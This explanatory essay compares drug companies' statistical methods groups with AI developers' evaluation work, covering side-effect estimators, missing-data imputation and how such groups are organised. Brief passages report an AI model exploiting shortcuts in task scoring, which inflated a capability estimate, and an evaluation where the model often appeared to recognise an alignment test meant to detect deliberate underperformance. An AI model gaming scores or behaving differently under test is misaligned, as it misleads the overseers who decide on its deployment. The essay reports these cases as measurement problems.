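# Methods groups in safety-critical organisations: what AI developers can learn from pharmaceutical statistics

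## What is a methods group, and why compare drug companies with AI developers?

A methods group is a team whose main job is to develop, check and spread ways of measuring or analysing, rather than to run one project. Many large drug companies have one, made up of statisticians who work out how to design and analyse clinical trials and help colleagues on particular drugs apply these methods. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to judge whether a model is safe enough to use inside the company or to release, which is difficult to measure. The two industries differ a good deal in their products and the law around them, but both must make decisions with serious consequences based on measurements that may be wrong.

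### When the standard measure does not fit

Suppose a drug company wants to know what proportion of patients will suffer a certain side effect within a year of starting its drug. The usual estimate, called the incidence proportion, is the number of patients who had the side effect divided by the number who took the drug. This works well if the trial followed everyone for the full year, but patients join at different dates, some drop out and some die.

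In an invented trial of 100 patients, ten have the side effect in the first six months. Then 40 others leave the count, and ten of the remaining 50 have the side effect in the second six months. The incidence proportion is 20%, but whether that is right depends on why the 40 left. If the researchers lost track of them, presumably about a fifth of them also went on to have the side effect, like the patients who remained, and the true figure is nearer 28%. If they died, they could no longer have it, and 20% is correct. The Kaplan-Meier method, a common correction for patients lost from the trial, treats deaths in the same way and so gives 28% in both cases. The Aalen-Johansen estimator, a formula that statisticians have had for decades, treats deaths separately and gives the right figure in both cases.

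*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarised how much this matters in real data, using 186 types of side effect from 17 trials and taking Aalen-Johansen as the benchmark. The incidence proportion was off by less than 5% on average, but in the worst cases it understated the risk threefold. Kaplan-Meier estimates were about 1.2 times the benchmark on average and up to five times the benchmark at worst. Errors like these can change what doctors read about a drug. European guidance calls a side effect "very common" at a risk of 10% or more, and Kaplan-Meier moved 14 of the 86 side effects that belonged under "common" into "very common".

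Several people could try to fix this. The project statistician, who is assigned to a particular drug or trial, could switch to the better estimator, but only for that trial, and would have to defend an unfamiliar analysis under deadline. An internal reviewer could object to the old estimator, but a reviewer who checks work against accepted guidance would probably have accepted it. Rufibach and colleagues looked at six guidelines on reporting harms and found that none of them discussed deaths and other events that prevent the side effect from occurring. Outsiders could do more in some ways. A regulator can change the rules for a whole industry, and an academic can publish the proof, though academics seldom hold the companies' trial data.

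A methods group has the time to study the problem across many trials and works closely enough with the data to do so. In this case, the work took a coalition of nine drug companies and three academic institutions. Kaspar Rufibach was then on a Roche team called Methods, Collaboration, and Outreach. The academic members wrote the analysis programs, and each company ran them on its own trials and sent back only summary figures, so nobody had to hand over patient records. The coalition also released free software. But the incidence proportion was still by far the most common choice in routine reporting when the summary appeared, which still called for new guidelines.

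AI developers have a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for the model GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were not counted. The comparison with side effects is imperfect, because the drug statisticians already had a correct formula, while AI developers often have no agreed correction.

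### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Safety work involves four jobs that discussions often conflate: inventing a method, applying it, checking someone else's use of it, and deciding whether the product goes ahead. In the side-effect case, Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen invented the estimator, and Rufibach's coalition then showed where the usual methods fail and made the better one easy to run. A project statistician applies it to a trial, a statistician at the regulator checks the analysis, and someone else decides whether patients get the drug.

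Each job can go wrong even when the others are done well. Every statistician on those 17 trials could have calculated the incidence proportion correctly, and every reviewer could have confirmed the arithmetic, but the answer might still have been wrong by a factor of three. More checks of the same kind would not have helped. Even a perfect estimate does not help patients if the person making the decision is free to ignore it.

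Methods groups invent methods and help apply them. Their role in the other two jobs is less settled. In *Statistical Methodology Groups in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Devenport, Mielke and colleagues (2026) want methodologists to advise early on trial designs but "not to serve as 'policeman.'"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates checking from deciding. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules, so this arrangement may not last.

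### How a drug and an AI model reach their users

The sponsor of a clinical trial is the company responsible for it, and usually pays for it too. The sponsor may hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run or analyse the trial. After laboratory and animal studies, a sponsor in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to respond. Trials then proceed in phases. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

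| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefit, gather more safety data, plan Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps a specific population; find rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
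| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety on the market | |

Multiplied together, the shares imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering Phase 1 get past Phase 3.

Much of the statistical work comes before the results. Pre-specification means fixing the main question, the measure and the analysis in writing before anyone sees the outcome, so that nobody can pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The written plan for a modern trial often includes an estimand, an exact statement of the effect the trial is meant to estimate, including how the analysis will treat patients who stop taking the drug. While a large trial runs, a data monitoring committee, usually independent of the sponsor, may review interim results and recommend stopping the trial.

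The sponsor then submits everything to the FDA. According to *Step 4*, the FDA's guide to this last stage, the review takes six to ten months. Each specialist examines their own part of the application, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The review team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

AI development has no numbered phases that every company must follow. A developer trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing a task well. For safety purposes, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides what follows into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in isolated computing environments. Once employees begin to use the model, the company shifts its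 focus to testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour closely. When the company releases the model to the public, it adds protections against misuse. Internal deployment has no real counterpart in the drug industry, where staff do not use the unreleased product in their daily work.

Developers also run evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or does under its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers' safety policies generally call for them during training, before deployment and after it. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and too little of it can make a model look weaker than it is. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, raising the amount of text a model could process and produce from 10 million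 to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the higher limit.

Results matter most near a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Some developers also want to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and proposes that some form of structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our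 first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which staff from four organisations, including METR, serve as embedded assessors, outsiders with access inside the company to examine its models or safeguards.

### Measuring a model and changing a model

Evaluation methodology is the study of how to design, run and interpret evaluations so that their conclusions hold. Alignment methods are techniques for making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend, and for checking that it does.

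A test of the model GPT-5.5 shows the kind of question that evaluation methodology addresses. Apollo Research, another outside testing organisation, tested it in a situation where the model understood that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. A model trying to avoid this would underperform on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its recorded reasoning gave moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples, according to OpenAI. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model answered honestly because it is honest or because it recognised the test. Retraining the model would not settle this, so somebody has to design a better test. The question matters because the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to thresholds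 that rest partly on evaluations, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

The two fields overlap in practice, since checking a model's behaviour is part of aligning it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats measurement as necessary for claiming any progress, and describes fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes making a particular system more aligned from working out how to measure alignment, but adds that designing measures is closely tied to alignment experiments and is often the hardest part of them.

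Statisticians in a drug company's methods group study how to find out what a drug does, while chemists make it. The statisticians' closest counterparts at an AI developer are therefore the people who work on evaluation methodology and those who check alignment. Staff who invent new ways of training a model to behave well do work closer to the chemists', and lessons from statistics apply to them less directly.

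### An earlier comparison of the two industries

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), Max Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, compares drug development with AI mainly under five headings: context, budget, checks and balances, scope, and scientific approach. On context, Schons notes that drug companies have had most of a century to develop their testing methods, while AI developers have had very little time. On checks and balances, Schons points to the many parties in drug development, such as contract research organisations and trial physicians, who are legally responsible for their own part. AI developers, by comparison, are mostly autonomous. On scope, Schons contrasts testing a drug for a stated group of patients with AI developers' practice of applying safety results well beyond the conditions they tested. On scientific approach, Schons describes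 how the drug industry puts numbers on acceptable risk, and argues for misuse tests as large as vaccine trials.

Schons estimates that quality and safety measures take 50–90% of research and development spending on drugs, but only a "low single-digit" percentage at AI companies. This comparison needs care because the drug figure depends heavily on what one counts. In Schons's breakdown of a $1 billion drug, clinical trials cost $335 million, laboratory and animal work $225 million, and failed candidates $330 million. Trials alone make up about a third of the total, adding laboratory and animal work raises the share to 56%, and adding failed candidates raises it to 89%. Much of that money goes on finding out whether the drug works, and Schons concedes that the costs are hard to separate. An AI developer would also report a higher share if it counted abandoned models and ordinary performance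 tests as "assurance".

The evidence for the AI figure is weaker. It consists of remarks by unnamed industry insiders and an estimated $100 million cost for ChatGPT, of which Schons says safety measures took a trivial part. The figure dates from 2024 and is not based on company accounts. Schons also proposes a minimum ratio of "1:10 (training costs to assurance measures)". Read literally, that means ten dollars of assurance for every dollar of training, but Schons describes it as lower than other proposals of 20% or a third, so it must mean one dollar of assurance for every ten of training. The broad contrast could well be right, but the numbers are too rough to show how large the gap is, and they don't show how an AI developer that closed it should spend the extra money.

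Schons compares whole companies and does not discuss methods groups. Devenport and colleagues discuss them as insiders, but their subject is drug development. Neither work tests whether a methods group would work at an AI developer, so the case for adopting one rests on analogy. A direct test would follow AI developers with and without such a group, or one developer before and after it set one up, and count something like how often staff had to correct an evaluation after a decision had relied on it.

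## What do statistical methodology groups do, and where do they sit in a drug company?

The fullest description of these groups is a March 2026 paper by Devenport and colleagues, written for the statistical methodology leaders' group at EFSPI, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry. The leaders' group has members from more than 25 mid-size and large drug companies and contract research organisations. Devenport and colleagues run methods groups themselves, so they know the work first-hand, but they also have an interest in companies continuing to pay for it, and they call methods groups "a strategic imperative". Their paper is therefore better evidence of how methodologists think a group should work than of how much difference one makes.

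### The work and what it requires

David Wright, head of statistical innovation at AstraZeneca, described the job on a 2026 episode of the podcast The Effective Statistician. One day he might solve a colleague's problem in a short chat at the coffee point, and on another he might spend a whole morning with a study team on a problem that will take weeks or months. When nobody needs help, he develops new methods and corrects papers. Jenny Devenport, who heads Roche's Methods, Collaboration, and Outreach team, said on the same episode that the job also includes noticing when one team's problem will come up across the company, then creating software and training that let every team deal with it.

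Devenport and colleagues name four requirements for this work. The first is close contact with the teams that develop drugs, because methodologists who stay away from projects may solve problems that nobody has, or offer solutions too complex to use. Devenport and colleagues therefore want methodologists to know which drugs the company is developing and where those programmes are struggling, and to meet project teams informally as well as in booked consultations.

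They also insist on dedicated time, because a project statistician can't develop a method properly between trial deadlines. One of their examples is cancer immunotherapy. Cancer trials commonly compare survival using the log-rank test, which is best at detecting a benefit when the drug lowers the death rate by the same proportion throughout the trial. Immunotherapies can take months to activate the immune system, so deaths before then add noise and hide some of the later benefit.

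Suppose a drug does nothing at first and then halves the death rate, and a third of all deaths in the trial come before it starts to work. The log-rank test in effect averages over the whole period, which leaves about two-thirds of the effect on the logarithmic scale the test uses. The trial then needs about (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many deaths as it would for a drug that worked from the start. A test that ignored the early deaths would reduce this to 1.5 times. But the statistician has to choose the cut-off before seeing the results, and if the drug turns out to work immediately, ignoring early deaths discards good evidence. Somebody has to try the alternatives on simulated trials with different delays, which is hard to fit around work on a live trial. A working group from several companies published guidance on the problem in 2023.

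Some of this time will produce nothing. Rufibach said on an earlier episode of The Effective Statistician that people have no clue "how many unfinished papers I have on my hard drive." Rufibach also urged managers not to reward efficient statisticians by giving them more of the same work. Project statisticians also need time to learn what the methods group has developed. In EFSPI's *Session 2 Pre meeting Survey Results* (2025), one answer to what heads of statistics should do to promote new methods was to make sure their staff have "the tools and time".

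The third requirement is connections with universities, regulators and other companies. On the same podcast as Rufibach, Mouna Akacha of Novartis gave an example from heart failure. Trials traditionally measured the time until a patient's first serious event, which ignores later events in a disease that people live with for years. Trying to change this took years of joint papers and courses with academics, as well as a formal opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. Companies that compete on drugs can cooperate in this way because, as Rufibach put it, their business is developing molecules and "everything else are tools."

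Until recently, much of this contact depended on personal connections. *Proposal for new EFSPI team* (Akacha, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) described companies developing the same innovations and training courses without coordinating. EFSPI founded the methodology leaders' group that September. According to EFSPI's *Newsletter 12th June 2026* (2026), the group's members met EMA statisticians in May to discuss covariate adjustment, which uses patients' characteristics at the start of a trial to make the results more precise. The group has also added AI to its shared priorities.

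Finally, Devenport and colleagues want a commitment to adoption, since a method that few people use adds little value. Methodologists have to provide software, templates and training, and help project statisticians through their first attempts. Wright said it can be tricky to get senior leaders to support a three- or five-year plan for this.

### How the job changes with the company

Devenport and colleagues sketch how different kinds of organisation handle this work. The table summarises their scheme, which is a set of generalisations, not survey results.

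| Organisation | Developing methods | Consultation | Education | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small biotech | Reacts to problems on particular projects | In-house statisticians give first advice and pass hard cases to outside consultants | Covers what the current team needs | Depends on individuals |
| Mid-size company | Follows the needs of its own drugs | Helps teams with specific problems and acts as a partner to development programmes | Runs training sessions and specialist groups | Leads research and teaching within specialist groups |
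| Large company | Covers near- and long-term topics, and builds tools to spread methods | Advises teams from the start of development to the end | Offers formal courses, apps and mentoring | Campaigns for new approaches and builds global networks |
| CRO | Specialises where expertise will win clients | Sells strategic advice as its core product | Teaches clients to use and interpret complex methods | Promotes methods to build its reputation and attract clients |

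A small biotech therefore does some of this work without a methods group. Large companies and CROs differ partly in how long they spend on a method. Jürgen Hummel, who has led methods groups at both kinds of firm and now works at Cytel, a CRO, said on The Effective Statistician that CROs more often tailor a published method to a client. Large companies are more likely to spend years developing new methods with academics.

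Staffing varies too. Some groups consist mainly of very senior people who divide their time between consulting and long-term research, while others mix senior and junior staff. Some employ software engineers, and others rely on the IT department, contractors or students. Devenport said that AI specialists sit with the methodologists in some companies and in a parallel group in others.

### Where the group sits

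At Roche, Rufibach did research in Basel, advised project teams, taught courses and joined outside working groups, but supervised nobody. Akacha's group at Novartis, also in Basel, advises on projects across all phases and disease areas. DIA (2021), an association for people who work in drug development, listed Akacha as the group's head. Wright's team at AstraZeneca works from Cambridge in England, Gothenburg in Sweden and Gaithersburg in the United States. At Pfizer, Statistical Research and Data Sciences belongs to the larger Global Biometrics and Data Management department, according to Northeastern University's *Keynote Speakers*. Devenport and colleagues give no headcounts or budgets, so another company can't use their paper to decide how large a group to build.

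The Pfizer arrangement fits what they recommend. They want the group inside the statistics department, where methodologists are peers of the project statisticians and can more easily talk through problems with them and bring them into methods work. They think credibility depends partly on experience, so methodologists should have worked on real trials and know what it is like to persuade doctors and managers under time pressure.

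But the statistics department alone can't change how a company runs trials. The paper also recommends that methodologists have direct access to senior leaders outside the department, such as the heads of clinical development and of research and development, ideally through seats on leadership teams. Those leaders can release money quickly and make a new method part of routine practice. Methodologists should also sit on the boards that advise on trial designs, where they can offer a view from outside the project before decisions are final.

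Methodologists in this position have many chances to persuade colleagues but little power to insist. In America, their groups often use the name "statistical innovation". At a 2024 meeting of these groups' network, the Statistical Innovation Community, participants reported many missed opportunities because nobody had involved them from the beginning. They also said that colleagues often treated them as "fire fighters" and gave them little recognition. One remedy they discussed was a "checkbox" step when a team writes a trial's protocol, the detailed plan for running it.

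A compulsory box would bring methodologists closer to the policing role that the European authors want to avoid. There is still a good case for a formal step, because a team can only ask for help with a problem it has noticed. In the side-effect example, the usual estimate looked fine to the statisticians who used it, so they had no reason to consult anyone. A rule that teams must talk to a methodologist early, but need not follow the advice, would catch some of these cases without giving the methods group a veto.

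The Americans also said that each group must decide whether to be a consulting team, which responds to requests, or a "lighthouse", which looks ahead. Devenport and colleagues want both, but urgent requests can easily displace long-term work unless someone reserves time for it.

### Objections to a separate group

Methods groups can be expensive because they often have a high proportion of senior experts, and their work may not show up in systems that record time against particular drugs. Executives may therefore see them as overhead during a merger or cuts. Devenport and colleagues reply that one good tool can help many teams, and cite successes such as better methods for finding the right dose in early cancer trials. But they don't estimate the savings from these examples, and they concede that the value is hard to express in money.

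On the podcast, Devenport answered the charge that these groups are merely nice to have by noting that only about 60% of Phase 3 trials succeed. (This is a share of trials, so it isn't comparable with the FDA's figure for the share of drugs that move on from Phase 3.) With failure this common, a lot of money is at stake, but many trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Better statistics can't make such a drug work, though they might help a company abandon it sooner.

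Individual methodologists have a similar problem getting credit. Rufibach pointed out that when a method spreads, other departments start promoting it themselves and the inventor is no longer mentioned. At the annual appraisal, the inventor's manager may then ask what impact the inventor has had.

A company may also come to depend on a few people whose knowledge and contacts leave with them. The authors do not address this risk separately, but some of their other proposals would help. When an expert leaves, the company still has the published software, the training materials and the project statisticians who have learned the method. The expert's relationships with regulators are harder to replace.

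Perhaps the most familiar objection to these groups is that they become isolated. A group may work on problems too far from current projects, or develop something useful but lack the people and tools to hand it over. The reply is that consulting keeps methodologists in touch with real trials, and that they should support project statisticians during the first uses of a method. This is plausible, but it describes a group that already works well. The American complaints suggest that contact can fail even where a company has a group, simply because project teams consult it too late.

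Another worry is groupthink. If a small set of experts with similar training rejects an idea, the company may lose it. Devenport and colleagues recommend hiring people of different backgrounds and seniority, and building networks of experts within and across companies. Hiring junior staff would also lower the average staff cost. Outside networks protect less reliably against groupthink, because the same few specialists tend to meet at the same conferences. Akacha also warned on the podcast that people often choose partners who think as they do.

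Lastly, project statisticians may feel that the methods group gets the interesting work and the prestige. The authors "firmly believe that the opposite is the case" and that a collaborative group raises morale, but they cite no staff surveys or retention figures. Sharing authorship, as they suggest, would probably help. So would the Statistical Innovation Community's proposal to let people move between project and innovation roles without treating them as separate careers. At the first meeting, in 2023, the Community described innovation as a fourth cornerstone of statistics departments, alongside data management, programming and biostatistics. Treating it as one would give methodologists more status, but it might also make the division between them and project statisticians more visible.

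### Voluntary networks and outside consultants

A company can also rely on volunteers. Devenport and colleagues cite a 2016 account by Kulmann and colleagues of an innovation centre at Bayer as an example of a decentralised approach, in which statisticians from across the company explore particular topics in addition to their normal jobs. Volunteers already know the projects and don't have to hand anything over to another department, and the company doesn't need to hire anyone. But a trial deadline will usually take priority over a voluntary project, which is the problem that dedicated time is meant to fix. Devenport and colleagues don't compare results at Bayer with those of a company that had a permanent group.

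Volunteers may do better with some structure. In 2013, a section of the American Statistical Association set up a committee, a process and a template for working groups that bring together industry, universities and government (Shardell and Natanegara, *Biopharmaceutical Section Cracks Code on Cross-Sector Collaborations*). A company could give its own volunteers a similar structure and set aside a fixed share of their working week for the work, though this would already be a step towards creating a methods group.

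A small company can hire an outside specialist for one difficult trial without paying for a permanent post. Devenport and colleagues accept that larger companies can also use consultants to fill gaps, but they object to relying on consultants exclusively. Someone in the company still has to judge whether the consultant's proposal suits the trial and will work with the company's systems. When the contract ends, the company needs a new one to get further advice, and it may lose the consultant's experience.

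These are fair points, and some of the authors work for firms that sell such advice. But the points only count against relying entirely on consultants, and a large company can combine the options. EFSPI's *Session 2 StatsLeaders Methods Leaders role plays* (2024) lists in-house methods groups and temporary workstreams alongside academics, start-ups and service providers, and recommends using both internal and external sources. The Americans suggested that the methods group could be the company's contact for outside consultants. It could then judge their proposals and keep what the company learns from them.

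### How common the groups are

Nobody seems to have properly counted how many drug companies have a statistical methodology group. EFSPI sent short questionnaires to 19 companies in October 2010 and July 2011, and nine replied. In its report, *Roles and career paths for statisticians in today's Pharmaceutical Industry*, four of the eight companies in the relevant table listed statistical methodology among their statisticians' responsibilities, but a company can do this without having a separate group. The report also says that "some companies" had methodological groups and that some offered a technical career path, but it gives no number for either. The respondents were mostly large firms, and EFSPI warned that the results could not represent the whole industry.

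In 2023, Akacha and colleagues wrote that many companies had methods groups or were setting them up, and that the numbers were growing. Devenport and colleagues treat the membership of the European leaders' group, which has one member from each of 25 companies, as a sign of demand. Some of those companies may not have a methods group, though, because the founding proposal also welcomed people who were still hoping to develop a methodology strategy. In the United States, people from more than 20 companies attended the 2023 meeting, but the two figures can't be added together because some firms, such as Novartis and AstraZeneca, are counted in both.

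Devenport said on the podcast that methodology groups are fairly common in large drug companies and less common in medium-sized and small ones, but declined to guess a percentage. Hummel said that few CROs, even the larger ones, have such a group, and called it a competitive advantage but "absolutely not a must-have".

### The published responses

EFSPI reported that the journal *Statistics in Biopharmaceutical Research* invited responses to the 2026 paper from José Pinheiro, Steven Snapinn and the Statistical Innovation Community, and that the authors wrote a rejoinder. Pinheiro had spoken for Johnson & Johnson at the 2023 American meeting, in a session on how companies organise these groups, so at least two of the three responses came from people close to the work.

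The disagreement Devenport described on The Effective Statistician was about how broad the groups' work should be. The Statistical Innovation Community and other discussants wanted methodologists to work well beyond clinical trials, because other parts of drug development could also use statistical thinking. Devenport gave company decision-making and operations as examples. A wider remit might help executives see the groups' value, but it would also add work for teams that said at the Community's 2024 meeting that they already had heavy workloads and limited resources. Devenport answered that companies organise this work differently, and that those with separate groups for it can still consult a methodologist occasionally.

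## How does a new statistical method become routine, and is it worth the cost?

Statisticians publish many new methods every year, but the Basel Biometric Society (2025) described a large gap between publication and broad use in the drug industry. For example, De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, cite an earlier review that found 73 methods designed for analysing side effects and no evidence that anyone used them in practice. They attribute this partly to statisticians not knowing about the methods and having little guidance on them. Their own search for methods that group related side effects found 18, of which 12 had at least a partial software package, so missing software is probably only part of the explanation.

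Rufibach, Wolbers and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Statistical Innovation in a Pharmaceutical Company*, define innovation as the successful use of an invention at scale, and illustrate it with three examples from their own company. They sum this up as

innovation = invention × commercialisation.

Commercialisation here has nothing to do with selling the method. It means getting many people to use it, through software, training and persuasion.

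The formula multiplies invention by commercialisation, so it gives no value to a brilliant method that nobody uses. Suppose a company scored 9 out of ten for invention and 1 for commercialisation. One more point of invention would raise the product from 9 to 10, but one more point of commercialisation would double it to 18. Neither factor has a real unit, so the formula is more a slogan than a measurement. It also doesn't account for poor methods that spread and do harm. Akacha, Kunz and Rufibach, in *How leaders are promoting innovation in drug development*, raised this problem with heads of statistics in 2024. One of their examples was responder analysis, which loses information by recording only whether each patient improved by a set amount.

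### What gets in the way

In a 2025 talk, also titled *Implementation of statistical innovation in a pharmaceutical company*, Rufibach lists seven hurdles: insufficient knowledge, a lack of case studies, a lack of user-friendly software, the regulators' position, support within the company, inertia, and the "statistician's mindset".

Rufibach explained several barriers to adopting new methods in The Effective Statistician's *driving statistical innovation barriers and strategies*. Project statisticians are busy with the next submission and may never hear of a new method. If they do propose one, colleagues in other departments ask for precedents, which a new method can't have. When estimands were new, Roche's methods group dealt with this by collecting early attempts from project teams, even before the international guidance was final, and sharing them while admitting that nobody had a perfect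 solution yet.

Software matters because a statistician who must write and check a program before using a new method will usually stay with the old one. Sabanés Bové, Seibold and colleagues (2026) write in *The statistical software revolution in pharmaceutical development* that executives sometimes ask why a drug company should develop statistical software at all. They answer that drug companies also employ accountants and lawyers without being in the business of banking or law. They also report that statisticians may have to wait for IT to give them modern tools, and that project teams copy code from one another instead of building something reusable. Programs that researchers wrote for themselves can be so hard to understand that others prefer to start again.

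Regulators and colleagues have to accept the method too. Rufibach told The Effective Statistician that people in a company often trust outsiders more than their own experts. He therefore recommended collecting favourable papers and public remarks from regulators for when someone asks whether the FDA agrees. He also said he might have to give the same talk 10 or 20 times to different audiences.

Rufibach wants inventors to put aside the "statistician's mindset", by which he means the habit of raising every assumption that might fail before adding that the proposal is great. That may help people explore ideas, but the habit is also how statisticians find out that an established method is wrong. Roche's best-documented change, for example, began with an assumption that did not hold.

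### How Roche changed the analysis of two large trials

Rufibach describes this work in the 2025 talk but had no part in it. Roche was running two very large and expensive Phase 3 trials in an important disease. The planned primary analysis, which would decide whether the trials had succeeded, did not match the trials' estimand.

An estimand has to specify how to account for patients who stop taking the drug. A "hypothetical" strategy estimates what the effect would have been if nobody had stopped. A "treatment policy" strategy counts patients' results whether or not they kept taking the drug, so it estimates the effect of being assigned the drug. Roche's trials used the treatment policy strategy.

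Patients who stop taking a drug often stop coming to appointments as well, so their later results are missing. For more than a decade, the standard analysis in trials that measure patients repeatedly has been the mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM). It assumes that the data are "missing at random", meaning that patients who left would have done about as well as patients in the same group who had similar earlier results and stayed. *Standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation* (Wolbers, Noci and colleagues, 2021) explains that this assumption is often a good starting point for the hypothetical question but is less plausible under a treatment policy strategy, because most of the patients who stayed were still taking the drug and most of those who left were not.

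In a hypothetical trial, patients who finish improve by 10 points on the drug and by 6 on placebo, and 20% of the drug group stop treatment and leave the trial. Under the usual assumption, those who left are counted as improving by 10 points too, so the drug group averages 10 and the effect is 10 − 6 = 4. But if the benefit disappears when people stop the drug, those who left should be counted as improving by 6 points, like the placebo patients. The drug group then averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and the effect is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.

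Statisticians call the second approach "jump to reference", because it assumes that patients who stop the drug jump to the results of the reference group, here placebo. A milder version assumes they keep the benefit they had gained by then. If the drug group was 2 points ahead when these patients stopped, they are given a result of 6 + 2 = 8, and the effect is 3.6. Wolbers and colleagues suggest that jump to reference may suit drugs that only relieve symptoms, while the milder version may suit drugs that change the course of the disease. Because the results are missing, they can't be used to check which assumption is right, so the choice depends on what doctors know about the disease, or on data from following more patients after they stop.

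Wolbers and colleagues compared these approaches in simulated trials, where they knew the true effect was 2.59 points. Simulated patients who stopped the drug got worse from then on at the same pace as the placebo group. The usual assumption gave 3.14, about 21% too high, and jump to reference gave 2.38, about 8% too low. The milder version gave 2.59, but it was bound to do well because it assumes exactly the pattern that the simulated patients followed.

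*Reference based multiple imputation* (2021) traces the idea of filling gaps from the placebo group to a 2013 paper by Carpenter and colleagues, and says that statisticians at first used it mostly to check how much a result depended on its assumptions. *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis* (2017) found that it gave smaller effects than the usual model, as expected, but the margin of error was a harder problem.

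In the invented trial, the new estimate is 80% of the difference between patients who finished on the drug and those on placebo. If that difference came out 1 point higher by chance, the estimate would rise by 0.8 points, so its margin of error should also be about a fifth smaller. The usual formula, Rubin's rules, leaves the margin almost unchanged. A company that switched methods would report a smaller effect with almost the same margin of error, and its trial would be more likely to fail.

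Wolbers and colleagues showed how much this matters with data from an antidepressant trial in which about a quarter of patients stopped treatment. Jump to reference reduced the estimated effect from 2.80 to 2.13 points on a depression scale. Under Rubin's rules, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing) rose from 0.013 to 0.060, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

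To solve this, they filled each gap with a single best prediction instead of many random draws, which is called conditional mean imputation. They then estimated the margin of error with the jackknife, which recalculates the effect with one patient left out at a time and measures how much the results vary. With this method, the p-value for jump to reference was 0.013. Repeating the calculation also gives exactly the same answer, while random draws can move a borderline p-value to either side of the significance threshold.

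The simulations gave similar results. The chance of detecting the drug's real effect was 92% under the usual assumption and 90% with jump to reference and the jackknife, but only 75% with jump to reference and Rubin's rules. Roche could therefore use a more suitable estimate with little loss in its chance of success, which presumably made the change easier to accept.

Some statisticians, including Cro and colleagues, whom Wolbers and colleagues cite, object to the smaller margin. They defend Rubin's rules, which preserve the loss of information that comes from missing patients. In the extreme case where every patient on the drug left at the start, jump to reference with the jackknife would give an effect of zero with almost no uncertainty, although nobody would have learned anything about the drug. Wolbers and colleagues find this reasoning sensible for checking how robust a result is, but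 for the primary analysis they prefer a margin that reflects how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the trial.

Besides a good paper, the teams running the trials needed software that Roche had validated and templates that put the results into the company's standard tables. The software became rbmi, a free R package. According to Rufibach, the statisticians started with no method, no validated software and no templates, and no regulator had seen the approach. The new method also gave a smaller effect than the old one, but the statisticians still persuaded Roche to change the primary analysis in both trials.

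This was bolder than Akacha's advice on the same podcast, which was to try a new method outside the main analysis first so that people could gain confidence in it. Devenport and colleagues present rbmi as an example of how dedicated time lets methodologists build a general tool instead of a rushed fix for one project. *Bayesian analysis of the causal reference-based model for missing data* (2025) uses the package to test a newer approach, which treats the amount of benefit that remains after patients stop treatment as uncertain.

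In the talk, Rufibach does not name the drug or the trials, or say how long the change took or how regulators responded. The case is good evidence that a small group of statisticians can change an important analysis, even when the new result is less favourable, but it does not show whether the change led to a better decision about the drug.

### Two methods with slower routes

SAVVY, the coalition behind the side-effect study in the first section, has found it harder to change practice. Rufibach said on The Effective Statistician that the better methods were already about 50 years old, so almost all the remaining work was commercialisation. But the old formula, the incidence proportion, was still the most common choice in 2024.

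Part of the reason is the size of the change. Roche had to decide about two trials, while routine side-effect reporting involves every trial and, as Rufibach pointed out, whole departments and their processes. Companies may also have little reason to go first. In the first section's invented trial, the old formula gave a risk of 20% when the true figure could be nearer 28%. If only one company corrected this, its drug would look more dangerous than a competitor's equally risky one. A methods group in a single company cannot remove this disadvantage, but guidelines that apply to every company would.

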